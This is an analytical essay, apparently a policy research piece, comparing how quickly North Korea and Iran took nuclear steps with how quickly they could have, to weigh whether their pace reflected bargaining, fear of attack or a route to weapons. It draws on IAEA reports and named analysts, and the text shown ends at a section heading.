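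The reactor restarted roughly on the schedule North Korea had given. At the end of December the IAEA reported that North Korea expected to need one to two months, and according to press reports, workers were loading 2,000 fresh rods, a quarter of the core. The Congressional Research Service (2004) dates the restart to January 2003. Officials at Yongbyon told Hecker that it was in February, and American officials confirmed the restart on 27 February. North Korea might have built some slack into its own estimate, but two months at most is quick for restarting a reactor that had been idle for more than eight years.

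The stored fuel is a better test, because outsiders had estimated how quickly North Korea could process it. Yongbyon's engineers told Hecker that they had reprocessed all 8,000 rods in one continuous campaign from mid-January to the end of June 2003, working four six-hour shifts a day. They put the plant's capacity at 375 kilograms of uranium a day. At that rate, the roughly 50 tonnes in the rods would take 133 days, but the campaign they described lasted about 166. They also said that the plant could handle 110 tonnes a year under normal conditions, and at that average rate 50 tonnes takes 166 days. The match is almost exact, so either the plant ran at its normal speed throughout or someone calculated the dates from the plant's rating.

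The plant may have been able to go faster. Wolfsthal put its throughput at 220 to 250 tonnes a year, enough to finish in under three months. But workers first had to remove the rods from 400 steel cans, each weighing several hundred pounds with about twenty bolts in its lid. Wolfsthal estimated that they could open 8 to 10 cans a day at best and empty them all in 40 to 50 days. Two of the four workstations were in poor condition, however, and the North Koreans had never used a third efficiently, so he thought the job could take 160 to 200 days. The earliest possible finish was between early April and mid-July, depending on which limit mattered most, and the end of June falls within that range.

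North Korea even exaggerated its speed. At talks in Beijing in late April, it told American officials that it had already finished reprocessing. If the dates Hecker heard are right, it was only about three fifths of the way through. A government that wanted credit for restraint would probably not have done this.

North Korea had expelled the inspectors, so nobody outside the country could check either date. When Hecker reached Yongbyon in January 2004, the storage pool no longer held the fuel. He picked one of the closed cans at random, and the workers opened it under water and showed him it was empty. His hosts also handed him a jar of what they said was plutonium metal, which was heavy and slightly warm. He judged that they had the equipment and skill to do what they claimed, but he could not confirm that the plant had run in the first half of 2003 or that the metal came from this fuel.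 He suspected that they had invited him because the Americans did not believe them.

Some of the work did stall in 2003, but for physical reasons. Hecker found cracked concrete and corroded steel at the 50-megawatt reactor and no sign of construction. By 2008 he thought neither of the larger reactors could be salvaged. The part of the fuel plant that treated uranium with fluorine had also decayed so badly during the freeze that North Korea abandoned the building. A state can end a freeze on paper in a day, but its plants may then take years to rebuild.

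On this evidence, North Korea did not deliberately go slowly in 2003. Peter Hayes of the Nautilus Institute, a research group on security in north-east Asia, wrote in *North Korea's Negotiating Tactics And Nuclear Strategy* (2003) that the country was taking small military risks and "reversible steps to obtaining nuclear weapons as fast as possible". He thought it had wavered until late March, when the war in Iraq persuaded it to commit to acquiring nuclear weapons. Writing on 18 April, he expected a prudent government to leave most of the spent fuel untouched and to run the reprocessing plant only occasionally, as a bargaining tactic. If the engineers told Hecker the truth, the plant had by then been running continuously for three months, since well before the decision Hayes inferred.

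The timing also fits a government that feared attack and saw an opportunity. Hayes judged that the risk of an American attack was probably lower than at any time since the Korean War, because the war in Iraq had stretched American forces. North Korean leaders may not have seen it that way. In January 2004 Vice Minister Kim Gye Gwan was still asking Hecker's group whether the United States would hold back if it concluded that North Korea had crossed a red line by restarting the reactor. Such fear could have made the leaders hurry to finish while American troops were busy elsewhere.

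### 2008: slowing down, going back and stopping

After North Korea tested a nuclear device in October 2006, negotiators revived the talks. North Korea shut down Yongbyon in July 2007, and that October it agreed to disable the plants. In return, the five other governments in the talks promised energy aid worth one million tonnes of fuel oil. The United States also agreed to take North Korea off its list of state sponsors of terrorism and to end sanctions under the Trading with the Enemy Act.

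Disabling meant making a restart harder but not impossible. Workers cut cooling pipes, removed furnaces and the machinery that fed fuel into the reprocessing plant, and stored the removed equipment. In his account of a February 2008 visit, printed in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *North Korea and Its Nuclear Program* (2008), Hecker estimated that North Korea would need 6 to 12 months to restart everything from that stage. If it finished unloading the reactor and gave up its stock of fresh fuel, he thought it would need 12 to 18 months.

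The unloading provides an unusually good measure of deliberate delay, because American technicians were on site and instruments counted the rods. It began in mid-December 2007 at 80 rods a day, but North Korea soon cut the rate to 30. Its officials said they had received only 200,000 of the million tonnes and were "adjusting the speed of disablement to the speed of the five parties". The Senate staff member who travelled with Hecker concluded that deliveries were indeed late.

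The rate kept falling. By 14 February workers had removed 1,440 rods, and when the next crisis ended in October they had removed about 60 per cent of the 8,000. Excluding the weeks when work stopped, they removed about 18 a day between February and October. By April 2009 the total had reached 6,500, or roughly 9 a day over the winter. The same people used the same equipment throughout. Low water in the cooling pool had delayed the start, but Hecker was clear that the later slowdown was intentional.

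North Korea was carrying out its agreement slowly in these months, and in August it began to reverse course. On 30 July 2008 the White House had delayed removing North Korea from the terrorism list until the country accepted a plan for verifying its declaration of past plutonium production. The plan required "full access upon request" to any site. Sigal recounts in *Can Washington and Seoul Try Dealing With Pyongyang For a Change?* that the October 2007 agreement did not mention verification. Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice had acknowledged in June that the administration was bringing forward issues from a later phase.

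North Korea stopped disabling the plants and announced on 26 August that it would consider restoring them. On 24 September the IAEA reported that it had removed its seals and cameras from the reprocessing plant at North Korea's request, and that North Korea planned to bring nuclear material into the plant within a week, which it did not do. On 9 October North Korea barred the inspectors from the whole site. Two days later the United States took North Korea off the terrorism list, after its negotiator, Christopher Hill, obtained an oral promise to allow limited sampling and, by mutual consent, access to undeclared sites. Within days the inspectors were back at work and North Korea had resumed disabling the plants.

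The best evidence that North Korea chose this pace is that it had done the same things much faster before. Cutting seals and sending inspectors away takes no engineering. In December 2002 North Korea cut the seals ten days after its first letter and had the inspectors out of the country after nineteen. In 2008 it took about six weeks from halting the disabling to remove the seals at the reprocessing plant, and about eight weeks to bar the inspectors from the site. It never expelled them from the country. At each stage it could have gone further, and it told other governments what it would do next. It also reversed course when it got what it had asked for.

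We can learn much less from the episode about engineering speed, because North Korea had few ways to move quickly in August. Even if its workers had rushed, it could not have restarted the reactor in two months, and Hecker expected repairs at the reprocessing plant to take months. In June it had also blown up the reactor's cooling tower in front of television cameras, although workers had already stripped out its inside.

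Factional disputes could also have caused delays. The Senate report suggested that military hardliners might be resisting the Foreign Ministry, and Hecker heard that military and industrial officials were furious that Americans had visited a missile factory. Factions may well have disagreed about what to give up, but that doesn't explain the dates well, because work stopped soon after the American delay and resumed just after the delisting.

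### 2009–13: quick reprocessing and an idle reactor

The talks broke down again in December 2008, when the United States, South Korea and Japan threatened to halt the energy aid unless North Korea accepted stricter verification in writing. The United Nations Security Council condemned North Korea's rocket launch in April 2009. On 14 April North Korea declared it was no longer bound by any agreement from the talks. It said it would restore the plants, reprocess the 6,500 rods removed during disabling, and look into building a light-water reactor, a type that needs enriched uranium. It also sent the inspectors away.

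North Korea announced on 25 April that it had begun reprocessing and later said it had finished by the end of August, about 128 days in all. The 6,500 rods would have held about 41 tonnes of uranium. According to figures Hecker heard in 2004, the plant would need 108 days to reprocess that much at full capacity and 135 at its normal rate. If the dates are true, North Korea again worked close to its technical limit, and it started within eleven days of its earlier announcement, although Hecker had expected the repairs to take months.

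The disabling had helped North Korea to reprocess the fuel rods, because the agreement had paid it to take them out of the reactor. Hecker had foreseen part of the problem. In 2008 he advised the other governments to let North Korea reprocess the rods under IAEA monitoring and then to remove 12 kilograms of plutonium, rather than leave 50 tonnes of spent fuel to ship abroad. The spent fuel was still in North Korea when the agreement failed.

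The reactor is the hardest to interpret. By Hecker's estimates, North Korea could have restarted it between late 2009 and late 2010. It did not announce the restart until April 2013, and satellite images showed signs of operation at the end of that August. Judged by dates alone, this is the longest delay in the record.

In November 2010 Sigal listed restarting the reactor among the things that North Korea had "yet to do", along with finishing a large enrichment plant and testing again. He urged the United States to act first. That same month North Korean engineers showed Hecker a new hall at Yongbyon and told him it held 2,000 centrifuges. The hall was in a building that had once made fuel rods for the reactor, and the engineers said they had started work on it in April 2009. Instead of restarting the reactor, North Korea had put its effort into enrichment and had moved quickly.

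North Korea also had practical reasons to neglect the reactor. In 2008 it had less than a quarter of a load of finished fuel. To make more, it would have had to rework bare rods intended for the unfinished 50-megawatt reactor. Hecker estimated in his report to the Senate committee that this would take about a year. North Korea also had to replace the cooling tower. The reactor would then have produced one bomb's worth of plutonium a year.

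Meanwhile, North Korea kept building the light-water reactor. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *North Korea Nuclear Chronology* (2011, updated to March 2013) records steady progress in satellite images, with the dome in place by August 2012. In February 2012 North Korea promised to suspend enrichment and tests and to admit inspectors, in return for 240,000 tonnes of American food aid. But on 16 March it announced a satellite launch, and on 17 April it abandoned the deal after the United States and others condemned the launch. The parties never carried out the deal, so the episode is weak evidence of whether North Korea would have kept its promise.

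North Korea's eventual restart of the old reactor was probably not slow either. Less than five months passed between the announcement and the first signs of operation. That is shorter than Hecker's shortest estimate from 2008, which suggests that workers had been preparing for some time.

### Bargaining or buying time

Sigal's explanation covers most of these episodes. He argues that North Korea wanted to end its hostile relationship with the United States and played tit-for-tat, cooperating when the American government kept its promises and retaliating when it broke them. He also says that North Korea escalated to force the United States back to negotiations and to improve its bargaining position. Several dates support him. North Korea suspended its treaty withdrawal in 1993 after reaching an agreement, let the canning of fuel go ahead after 1998 once talks resumed, and reversed its steps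 in 2008 within days of the delisting.

Sigal's account fits the winter of 2002–03 less well. Shortly before North Korea cut the seals, he listed the moves it still had in reserve: renouncing the Agreed Framework, throwing out the inspectors, opening the cans of spent fuel and restarting the reactor. It made nearly all of them within about three months. This was retaliation, but North Korea used up most of its remaining threats at once when it could have carried them out one by one. However, the United States gave it little reason to go slowly. In January 2003 American officials said they were willing to talk but would offer nothing in exchange for compliance.

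A rival explanation is that North Korea always wanted the bomb and negotiated to gain time, accepting the 1994 freeze because it meant to replace plutonium with secret enrichment. Sigal found this implausible, arguing that a government determined to arm would not have given up plutonium it could have had for an enrichment plant that did not yet exist. He also asked why North Korea's negotiator admitted to enrichment when an American envoy confronted him in October 2002, if the country had chosen it because it was easy to hide. Sigal took the admission as an offer to trade.

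Later events undercut that second argument. North Korea soon denied having admitted anything. It told Hecker in 2004 that it had no enrichment equipment or scientists, and in 2008 it again denied that the programme existed. In 2010 it showed Hecker 2,000 centrifuges. Sigal also suggested checking whether North Korea had tried to buy enrichment equipment in 2000, when the United States was cooperating. If it had, tit-for-tat would not explain the programme.

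The plutonium stock also supports the rival explanation. By Sigal's own figures, it grew from one or two bombs' worth when George W. Bush took office in 2001 to six or eight by October 2006. North Korea did not hand over any separated plutonium in any of these episodes. It accepted seals, allowed access and stopped using an ageing reactor, and it could reverse most of these steps.

But delay alone does not easily explain why North Korea left five or six bombs' worth of plutonium in a pool for eight years. Hecker concluded in 2008 that the leadership had decided to end plutonium production for good if the other governments kept their promises, but had retained "a hedge" in case they did not. The International Crisis Group's *North Korea* (2003) said that nobody knew whether North Korea was truly willing to negotiate its weapons away. At the Beijing talks that April, North Korea had asked for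 security assurances, a pledge not to seek regime change, economic aid and energy, while the United States had insisted that it dismantle its programme first.

North Korea's aims may also have changed. It was willing to trade its plutonium in 1994, when it had at most one or two bombs, but might not have been by 2009, after it had tested one and seen the United States overthrow Saddam Hussein. In 2008 it still exchanged small concessions for small ones. No government ever fully delivered what it had promised, so we don't know whether North Korea would have made a larger exchange.

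In the table, "feasible" means the best estimate of the shortest time a step would take, and "actual" means what happened or, for the two reprocessing campaigns, what North Korea said happened.

| Episode | Feasible time | Actual time | Announced? | Reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty withdrawal, 1993 | 3 months' notice | Suspended one day short of 3 months | Yes | Yes, until January 2003 |
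| Unloading the reactor, 1994 | About 100 days at the 2007 starting rate | Weeks | Yes | No |
| Reprocessing that fuel, 1994–2002 | About half a year, after cooling | Not done for 8 years | No step taken | No step taken |
| Removing inspectors, December 2002 | Days | 19 days from the first letter | Yes | No; they returned in July 2007 |
| Treaty exit, January 2003 | 3 months' notice | 1 day | Yes | No |
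| Reactor restart, early 2003 | 1 to 2 months | 1 to 2 months | Yes | Shut down in July 2007 |
| Reprocessing 8,000 rods, 2003 | About 3 to 6½ months | 5½ months | Yes, with conflicting dates | No |
| Unloading the reactor to disable it, from December 2007 | 100 days | 60 per cent done after 10 months | Yes, including the slowdown | Overtaken by the 2009 breakdown |
| Halting the disabling and barring inspectors, August–October 2008 | Days | About 8 weeks, in stages | Yes | Yes, within days of delisting |
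| Reprocessing 6,500 rods, 2009 | 3½ to 4½ months | About 4 months | Yes | No |
| Reactor restart after April 2009 | 6 to 18 months | More than 4 years | Yes, in April 2013 | No |

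## Did Iran expand enrichment more slowly than it could have?

Iran is easier to judge than North Korea because, until June 2025, inspectors could enter its enrichment plants, count the running cascades and check the uranium they produced. Inspectors had lost much of their other access after February 2021.

Iran expanded enrichment to higher purities much more slowly than it could have. It waited almost 32 months after the American withdrawal to enrich to 20 per cent, a step its officials said would take days. It later made 60 per cent uranium for two years at about an eighth of the rate the same machines later reached. There is less sign of restraint in its total output of low-enriched uranium, which by its own account was back at the old level by September 2020. There is also less sign of restraint in how fast it built new centrifuges, because it seems to have had real trouble building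 them.

### A year of compliance and five steps

The United States left the nuclear deal on 8 May 2018. Iran kept to the limits for another year, then announced the first of five steps away from them on 8 May 2019. The others followed on 7 July, 5 September and 5 November 2019 and on 5 January 2020, at intervals of 60, 60, 61 and 61 days. Engineering work rarely finishes so regularly, so Iran was evidently following a calendar. Dina Esfandiary, then a research fellow at Harvard, suggested a reason for the interval in Good Authority, a political science website. Under the deal's complaints procedure, United Nations sanctions could return after 65 days, so a 60-day deadline left Iran five days to decide whether to carry out its threat.

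Iran first dropped the caps on its stocks of enriched uranium and heavy water, then the limit on purity. Its third step ended the limits on centrifuge research. The fourth restarted enrichment at Fordow, a plant inside a mountain where the deal had imposed a fifteen-year ban on work with uranium. The fifth removed the cap on the number of centrifuges.

Iran took its first step, exceeding the cap on its enriched uranium stock, more slowly than it could have. Crisis Group's *Iran Challenges Remaining Partners to Save Nuclear Deal* (2019) put the stock at 163.8 kilograms of uranium in February 2019, about 39 kilograms below the cap. It estimated that Iran could make around 100 kilograms of low-enriched uranium a month. At that rate, Iran would have passed the cap within three weeks of its announcement, even if the 100 kilograms is the weight of the gas and not just the uranium in it. Iran passed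 the cap on 1 July, 54 days after the announcement.

The early steps also did little to shorten Iran's breakout time, the time it would have needed to make enough material for a bomb. Albright and Stricker (2019), in *IAEA Iran Safeguards Report Analysis*, calculated in September 2019 that it had fallen by only half a month. They worked at the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group that was generally sceptical of Iran's intentions. By November 2020 the institute put breakout time at about three months, down from a year, according to The Iran Primer.

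Most of that fall came from the growing stock. According to the Jerusalem Center for Public Affairs, Salehi, the head of Iran's Atomic Energy Organization, said in November 2019 that daily output at Natanz had risen from 450 grams to 5 kilograms in two months. In September 2020 the organisation's spokesman said that Iran was making 250 to 300 kilograms a month, as much as before the deal. Inspectors' figures quoted by Crisis Group roughly support him. Between two quarterly reports that summer, the stock grew from 1,571.6 to 2,105.4 kilograms of uranium, or very roughly 260 kilograms of gas a month. The stock included uranium of different low purities, so its total weight is only an approximate guide to how much enrichment work the plant did.

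Iran was much slower to add machines. In January 2020, two days after an American drone killed General Qasem Soleimani, Iran said it was no longer bound by any limit on the number of centrifuges it ran. Eleven months later, the main plant at Natanz was running 30 cascades of first-generation (IR-1) machines, the number the deal allowed, and one cascade of a newer model, the IR-2m (IAEA, 2020). The deal had put about 1,000 IR-2m machines into storage at the same site. Iran did not tell the inspectors until December 2020 that it would install three more IR-2m cascades, and by November 2021 it was running six.

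### Twenty per cent

Iranian officials said many times that they could resume enriching uranium to 20 per cent within days. In August 2017 Salehi said it would take five days, according to Majidyar's *Top Iranian Nuclear Official* (2017). He later said that Fordow could start two cascades within four days and add two more within a week or two, the Middle East Institute reported. After the American withdrawal he estimated three or four days. In September 2019 the organisation's spokesman, Behrouz Kamalvandi, said "one to two days", as quoted in Israel Hayom's *Iran warns it may resume production of 20% enriched uranium this week* (2019).

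Iran began enriching to 20 per cent on 4 January 2021, sixteen months after Kamalvandi's claim. The claim turned out to be accurate, although a government making a threat has reason to exaggerate. IRNA's *20% Uranium Enrichment Started in Fordow Facility* (2021), from Iran's state news agency, quoted Kamalvandi as saying that the work took 12 hours. According to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021), Iran used 1,044 IR-1 machines, the number the deal had left at Fordow, in linked pairs of cascades. These machines had been enriching uranium since November 2019, and Iran fed them uranium from its existing stock. Iran therefore had the machines and the feed for 20 per cent by late 2019 at the latest, and chose not to use them for it.

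For most of that time, Iran gave up less by waiting than the gap between two days and 32 months suggests, because Kamalvandi was talking about how soon Iran could start, not how much it could make. In early 2025 Fordow's IR-1 machines used about 6.5 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 5 per cent for every kilogram they raised to 20 per cent. At that ratio, Iran's whole stock in February 2019 would have yielded about 25 kilograms, and probably less, since it was enriched to only 3.67 per cent. Either amount is far too little for a bomb. By November 2020 the stock was 2,443 kilograms, enough for well over 300 kilograms at 20 per cent if Iran had used all of it. The delay mattered most in the last year, when Iran had plenty of low-enriched uranium but still wasn't raising it to 20 per cent.

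A law ended the delay. On 27 November 2020 gunmen killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the scientist whom Western governments regarded as the head of Iran's past weapons work, and Iran blamed Israel. Parliament responded in December with a law that required Iran's atomic agency to make 120 kilograms of 20 per cent enriched uranium a year, install 1,000 IR-2m centrifuges within three months and 1,000 of the more advanced IR-6 by the end of 2021, and restrict inspections from late February. The Iran Primer's *Part 4* (2021), a reprint of an Arms Control Association guide, notes that Iran could suspend these measures in return for certain sanctions relief. Rouhani's government had opposed the law but complied. The IAEA's *Iran Begins Enriching Uranium to 20 Percent at Fordow* (2021) quotes a letter of 31 December in which Iran cited the law as its reason for enriching to that level.

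The law made Iran's threat more credible, because the officials running the centrifuges could no longer simply switch them off. Schelling thought a threat was weaker if whoever made it could call it off at will. In a television interview translated in MEMRI's *Ali-Akbar Salehi, Head Of The Atomic Energy Organization Of Iran* (2021), Salehi said that Iran could not stop enriching to 20 per cent even if it wanted to. He also said his staff had made 25 or 26 kilograms in less than a month, when the law required only 10. The law therefore explains why Iran started in January and could not easily stop, but not the speed, which Salehi's agency chose.

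Salehi also said, on 26 February, that Iran could enrich to 60 per cent within 24 hours and that the law already allowed it. Iran waited another seven weeks. On 11 April an explosion damaged the main plant at Natanz, in sabotage that many people attributed to Israel, and Iran began enriching to 60 per cent within days. *U.S. Intelligence on Iran*, from the Iran Primer, gives the date as 16 April, although the IAEA counts production from the 14th. American intelligence agencies had predicted a week earlier that Iran would probably consider this step if it did not get relief from sanctions. Talks on restoring the deal had just begun in Vienna, so Iran took its most alarming step yet while it had someone to bargain with. If fear of attack had been the main reason Iran had been slow, we would expect it to have been more careful just after an attack on its plant.

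### Sixty per cent

At first Iran enriched uranium to 60 per cent only in small quantities, in two linked cascades at its pilot plant at Natanz. In June 2022, after the IAEA's board censured it, Iran removed the surveillance equipment that the agency had installed under the deal. That November it began enriching to 60 per cent at Fordow as well, in two cascades with a total of about 350 IR-6 centrifuges.

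In mid-2023 the United States and Iran reached an informal, unwritten understanding. Iran slowed its output of uranium enriched to 60 per cent for several months, then sped up again towards the end of the year. Iran had the same machines throughout, so a lack of capacity does not explain the slowdown.

The events of late 2024 are a clearer test. In November the IAEA's board was about to vote on another censure. Iran offered to stop adding to its stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which stood at 182.3 kilograms, if the resolution failed, according to Murphy's *Iran Offers to Cap Sensitive Uranium Stock as IAEA Resolution Looms* (2024). Daily Sabah put the proposed cap at around 185 kilograms. Rafael Grossi, the head of the agency, told the board that inspectors had seen Iran begin preparations for the cap on 16 November at both Fordow and Natanz (IAEA 2024). The board passed the censure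 on 21 November. On 5 December, Iran began feeding the two Fordow cascades with uranium enriched to up to 20 per cent instead of up to 5 per cent.

The change had a large effect because the new feed contained about four times as much uranium-235, so the machines had far less to remove. Output at Fordow rose to over 34 kilograms a month, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). The agency's totals suggest that the earlier rate was, very roughly, a little over 4 kilograms of uranium a month. Fordow made 432.3 kilograms of gas at 60 per cent between November 2022 and the middle of May 2025, and about 275 kilograms of that came after the change, which leaves about 157 kilograms of gas for the two years before it. Iran had held a stock of 20 per cent uranium since 2021, so it could have made the change much earlier.

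| Date | Stock at up to 60 per cent (kg of uranium) | Average monthly growth since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 17.7 | |
| Late October 2024 | 182.3 | under 5 |
| 8 February 2025 | 274.8 | about 27 |
| 17 May 2025 | 408.6 | about 42 |
| 13 June 2025 | 440.9 | about 36 |

The last figure is an estimate from the September 2025 edition of the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran*. It amounts to about 264 kilograms of uranium-235, roughly ten times the 25 kilograms the agency treats as enough for one weapon.

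However, Iran could not have kept up this rate for long, because it was using up its 20 per cent uranium. That stock fell from 606.8 kilograms in early February to 184.1 kilograms on 13 June, and at that pace it would have run out in early August. The increase also took less enrichment work than the number of kilograms might suggest, because Iran was mostly enriching 20 per cent uranium it already had. By the measure used earlier, uranium at 20 per cent is already about 90 per cent of the way to weapons grade, and uranium at 60 per cent is about 97 per cent of the way.

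On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. The same day, Iran told the agency that it would use another part of Fordow to make more 20 per cent uranium, replace the plant's old IR-1 machines with IR-6s, and open a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. The extra 20 per cent uranium would have helped to replace the feed that Fordow was using up. Israel attacked the next day, before inspectors could visit the new site.

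### Machines installed and machines running

The inspectors also counted how many of the installed cascades were enriching uranium. At the end of May 2025 the figures were as follows.

| Plant and machine | Cascades installed | Cascades running |
|---|---|---|
| Natanz main plant, IR-1 | 36 | 36 |
| Natanz main plant, IR-2m | 39 | 31 |
| Natanz main plant, IR-4 | 23 | 12 |
| Natanz main plant, IR-6 | 3 | 3 |
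| Fordow, IR-1 | 6 | 6 |
| Fordow, IR-6 | 10 | 7 |
| Natanz pilot plant, all types | 8 | 7 |
| Total | 125 | 102 |

Iran was running about four fifths of its cascades, and every idle one used newer machines. Much of this gap can be explained without assuming that Iran was holding back. Iran had installed five of the IR-4 cascades in the previous three months. The three idle IR-6 cascades at Fordow had not gone through the preparation that comes before enrichment, and Iran had not yet reinstalled the equipment that feeds gas into that unit. It had started four more IR-2m cascades since February. The main plant was running 82 cascades, up from 31 in December 2020, and appears to have still been expanding, with some new machines not yet started. The IAEA did not say why the rest were idle.

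Iran had missed its own targets for new machines before. The law of December 2020 required 1,000 IR-6s by the end of 2021, but by that November Iran had installed 189 at Fordow and was far short even counting the machines at the pilot plant. Sabotage was part of the reason. Salehi said that after an attack on the workshop that assembled advanced centrifuges, Iran restored 60 to 70 per cent of its capacity within a month. Iran also postponed commissioning the heavy-water reactor at Arak from 2023 to 2025, with operation to follow in 2026.

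In the Washington Institute's *Iran's Six Potential Nuclear Steps*, written on the eve of the first step in May 2019, the former Israeli military analyst Omer Carmi had argued that Iran would face serious technical problems if it tried to restart enrichment on a large scale. Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei had set a target of 190,000 units of separative work a year, which Carmi called "ridiculous", and the machines the deal allowed could do only a few thousand. Carmi was largely right about the new centrifuges. But technical problems do not explain why Iran kept cascades at Fordow enriching to 4.5 per cent for more than a year when it could have switched them to 20 per cent overnight.

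Carmi gave a second reason for caution. He thought Iran's leaders knew that a large restart could help unite other governments against them, so they preferred to keep it as a threat. Esfandiary similarly argued that Iran did not enrich at Fordow or restrict inspectors in May 2019 because other governments would immediately have seen either step as a serious violation that invited more sanctions. Iran did both within two years. By then it had received little from the Europeans, so it had less reason to think that restraint would keep them on its side.

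### Leverage, fear or a route to the bomb

Iran's leaders said they were bargaining. On the day of the first step, Rouhani told his cabinet that Iran was announcing "the reduction of our commitments, not withdrawal". When Iran reached 20 per cent enrichment in January 2021, Zarif wrote that its measures were "fully reversible upon FULL compliance by ALL". A government that could not go faster, or that wanted a bomb, would say similar things, so these statements are weak evidence unless Iran's behaviour matched them.

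Iran held back in several ways. Crisis Group thought in May 2019 that Iran had chosen "minimum retaliatory measures" to keep the deal alive until the American election in November 2020, and until that election Iran did not enrich above 4.5 per cent or end the extra inspections the deal had added. It did keep inspectors out of two locations that the IAEA had asked to visit, and agreed to let them in only in August 2020. Iran then started enriching to 20 per cent sixteen days before Joe Biden, who wanted to return to diplomacy, took office. It might have waited if it had only wanted to preserve the deal, but it had reason to start then if it expected negotiations and wanted more to bargain with. The law and the killing of Fakhrizadeh would have pushed it to do so anyway.

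The idea of having more to trade also appears in *60 days to save the JCPOA*, a European Council on Foreign Relations article that drew on conversations with Iranian officials in 2019. It argued that Iran wanted to press Europe and China for economic help, and perhaps also to improve its position in case the United States returned. After breaking some limits, Iran could offer to go back to the original terms in such talks instead of having only further concessions to offer. Officials have an obvious interest in giving this explanation to a European researcher, but it explains the early steps better than a drive for the bomb does, because those steps shortened breakout time by only two weeks.

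American intelligence agencies reached a similar view. In a report to Congress, printed in The Iran Primer's *U.S. Intelligence on Iran's Nuclear Advances* (2024), they judged that Iran was using its nuclear programme "for negotiation leverage and to deter and respond to perceived international pressure" and that, as of 26 September 2024, it was not building a weapon. They predicted that Iran would probably respond to a new censure by considering more centrifuges, a larger stock, enrichment to 90 per cent or a threat to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The government released the report on 5 December, the same day Iran changed the feed at Fordow, which bore out part of the forecast. The judgment is more credible because the agencies worked for a government that had no interest in making Iran look restrained. But the published version contains little of the evidence behind it and does not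 specify how much of Iran's behaviour was bargaining and how much was deterrence.

The same report also supported the view that the small steps were a route to a bomb. It said that Iran's activities had left the country better placed to build one, that its stocks were far larger than its stated uses required and that Iranian officials had begun to discuss the value of nuclear weapons publicly. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had said in January 2021 that enrichment to 20 per cent proved Iran was seeking a weapon. The State Department, by contrast, called the same step "nuclear extortion", which implies that Iran was using it to bargain. The history of Fordow also favours Netanyahu's view. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Conversion of Fordow*, Iran first ordered the plant in the early 2000s to make weapons-grade uranium for a secret programme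 to build five bombs. Iran switched it to low enrichment only after Western intelligence agencies found it.

Each pause also left Iran with more than it had before. In 2019 it would have needed about a year to make enough material for one bomb. By late 2024 some experts thought ten days might be enough, though building a warhead would take several more months or over a year. A government that wanted to reach this position without being attacked could have acted much as Iran did.

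However, Iran did not take several steps that a weapon would require. As far as the inspectors knew, it never made a stock of uranium enriched to 90 per cent. It had equipment at Isfahan ready to make uranium metal, but in May 2025 the inspectors found that Iran had still put no nuclear material into it. Iran also let them verify all the 60 per cent uranium it produced. These facts are good evidence that Iran was not rushing to build a weapon, but they do not rule out that its government meant to take the last steps later. The Soufan Center, a New York research group on security, reported in *Iran Holds Fast in Talks with U.S* (2025) that Iranian leaders believed President Trump would not use force unless they began to build a device. That belief would have given them good reason to stop just short of building one, whether or not they were bargaining.

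The offer of November 2024 is also weaker evidence of bargaining than it seems. Iran would have given up some growth, but it would have kept its 182.3 kilograms of 60 per cent uranium, enough for about four bombs if enriched further, and could have continued making 20 per cent uranium. During the slowdown of 2023 Iran went further and diluted some of its 60 per cent uranium, but it kept most of that stock too.

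Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent also kept growing in the spring of 2025, by about 40 kilograms a month, during five rounds of talks with the United States that began on 12 April. The Soufan Center thought Iran meant to put pressure on the American negotiators. That is possible, but Iran would have done the same if it simply wanted the uranium. If it had wanted to reassure the United States, it could have slowed down, as it had in 2023.

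No single explanation fits all seven years. Until the end of 2020, the best explanation is that Iran was bargaining and did not want to push the Europeans to side with Washington. In 2021, Iran's parliament and the attacks on the country's scientists and nuclear plants affected the pace of enrichment at least as much as any negotiating plan, and Rouhani's government no longer fully controlled that pace. From December 2024, Iran was producing uranium enriched to 60 per cent about as fast as its centrifuges and feed allowed. It could still call this leverage, but the uranium was now useful to it with or without a deal.

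### What Iran could not undo

In February 2021 the Arms Control Association estimated that Iran's breaches would take three months to undo. It repeated the estimate a year later, although Iran had meanwhile begun enriching to 60 per cent, made uranium metal and installed hundreds more advanced centrifuges. The estimate covered work that Iran's engineers knew how to do quickly. At Fordow they would have to stop enrichment, remove the uranium and take out the pipes that joined the cascades in pairs. At Natanz they would have to reset the cascades to the old purity and dismantle the extra machines. The association did change its warning about knowledge. In 2021 it said that Iran's engineers would gain knowledge from the planned breaches that no agreement could reverse, and a year later it said that they had already gained such knowledge from several breaches.

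By 2025 even the physical part would have taken much more work. Iran's total stock of enriched uranium was almost 50 times the deal's cap. Diluting only its 60 per cent uranium to 3.67 per cent with natural uranium would have produced nearly nine tonnes, more than 40 times the cap. Iran would have had to dilute the uranium much further or, with another country's consent, send it abroad.

Iran's engineers had also gained experience. In 2022 the Arms Control Association noted that Iran was testing so many kinds of centrifuge that it did not seem to have chosen a successor to the IR-1. Three years later Iran was running dozens of cascades of three newer models in regular production. A restored deal could have put those machines back under seal, but Iran would have known which designs worked and how to install and run them in large numbers, so it could have rebuilt faster than it could have in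 2015. The association had worried little about this in 2022 because it expected inspectors to notice if Iran tried to take machines out of storage.

That reassurance depends on inspectors knowing how many machines exist, and by 2025 they did not. In February 2021 Iran stopped letting them monitor the production of centrifuges and their parts, and in June 2022 it removed the cameras. The IAEA said in May 2025 that it had lost track of how many centrifuges, rotors (the spinning tubes inside them) and bellows Iran had made, and that it would not be able to restore this knowledge. It had also lost track of Iran's heavy water and uranium ore concentrate. The inspectors could count every machine at Natanz and Fordow, but they had no independent way to tell whether Iran had built others and stored them elsewhere. Iran had also kept them out of undeclared sites for more than four years.

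A return to the deal would therefore have started from numbers that Iran supplied. Inspectors could have checked its factory records against its purchases of steel and carbon fibre, and with enough access they might have become fairly confident in those numbers. The three-month estimate did not include time for this work, because in February 2022 the association still expected Iran to hand over its recordings once the parties restored the deal.

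## Did moving slowly win concessions or prevent attack?

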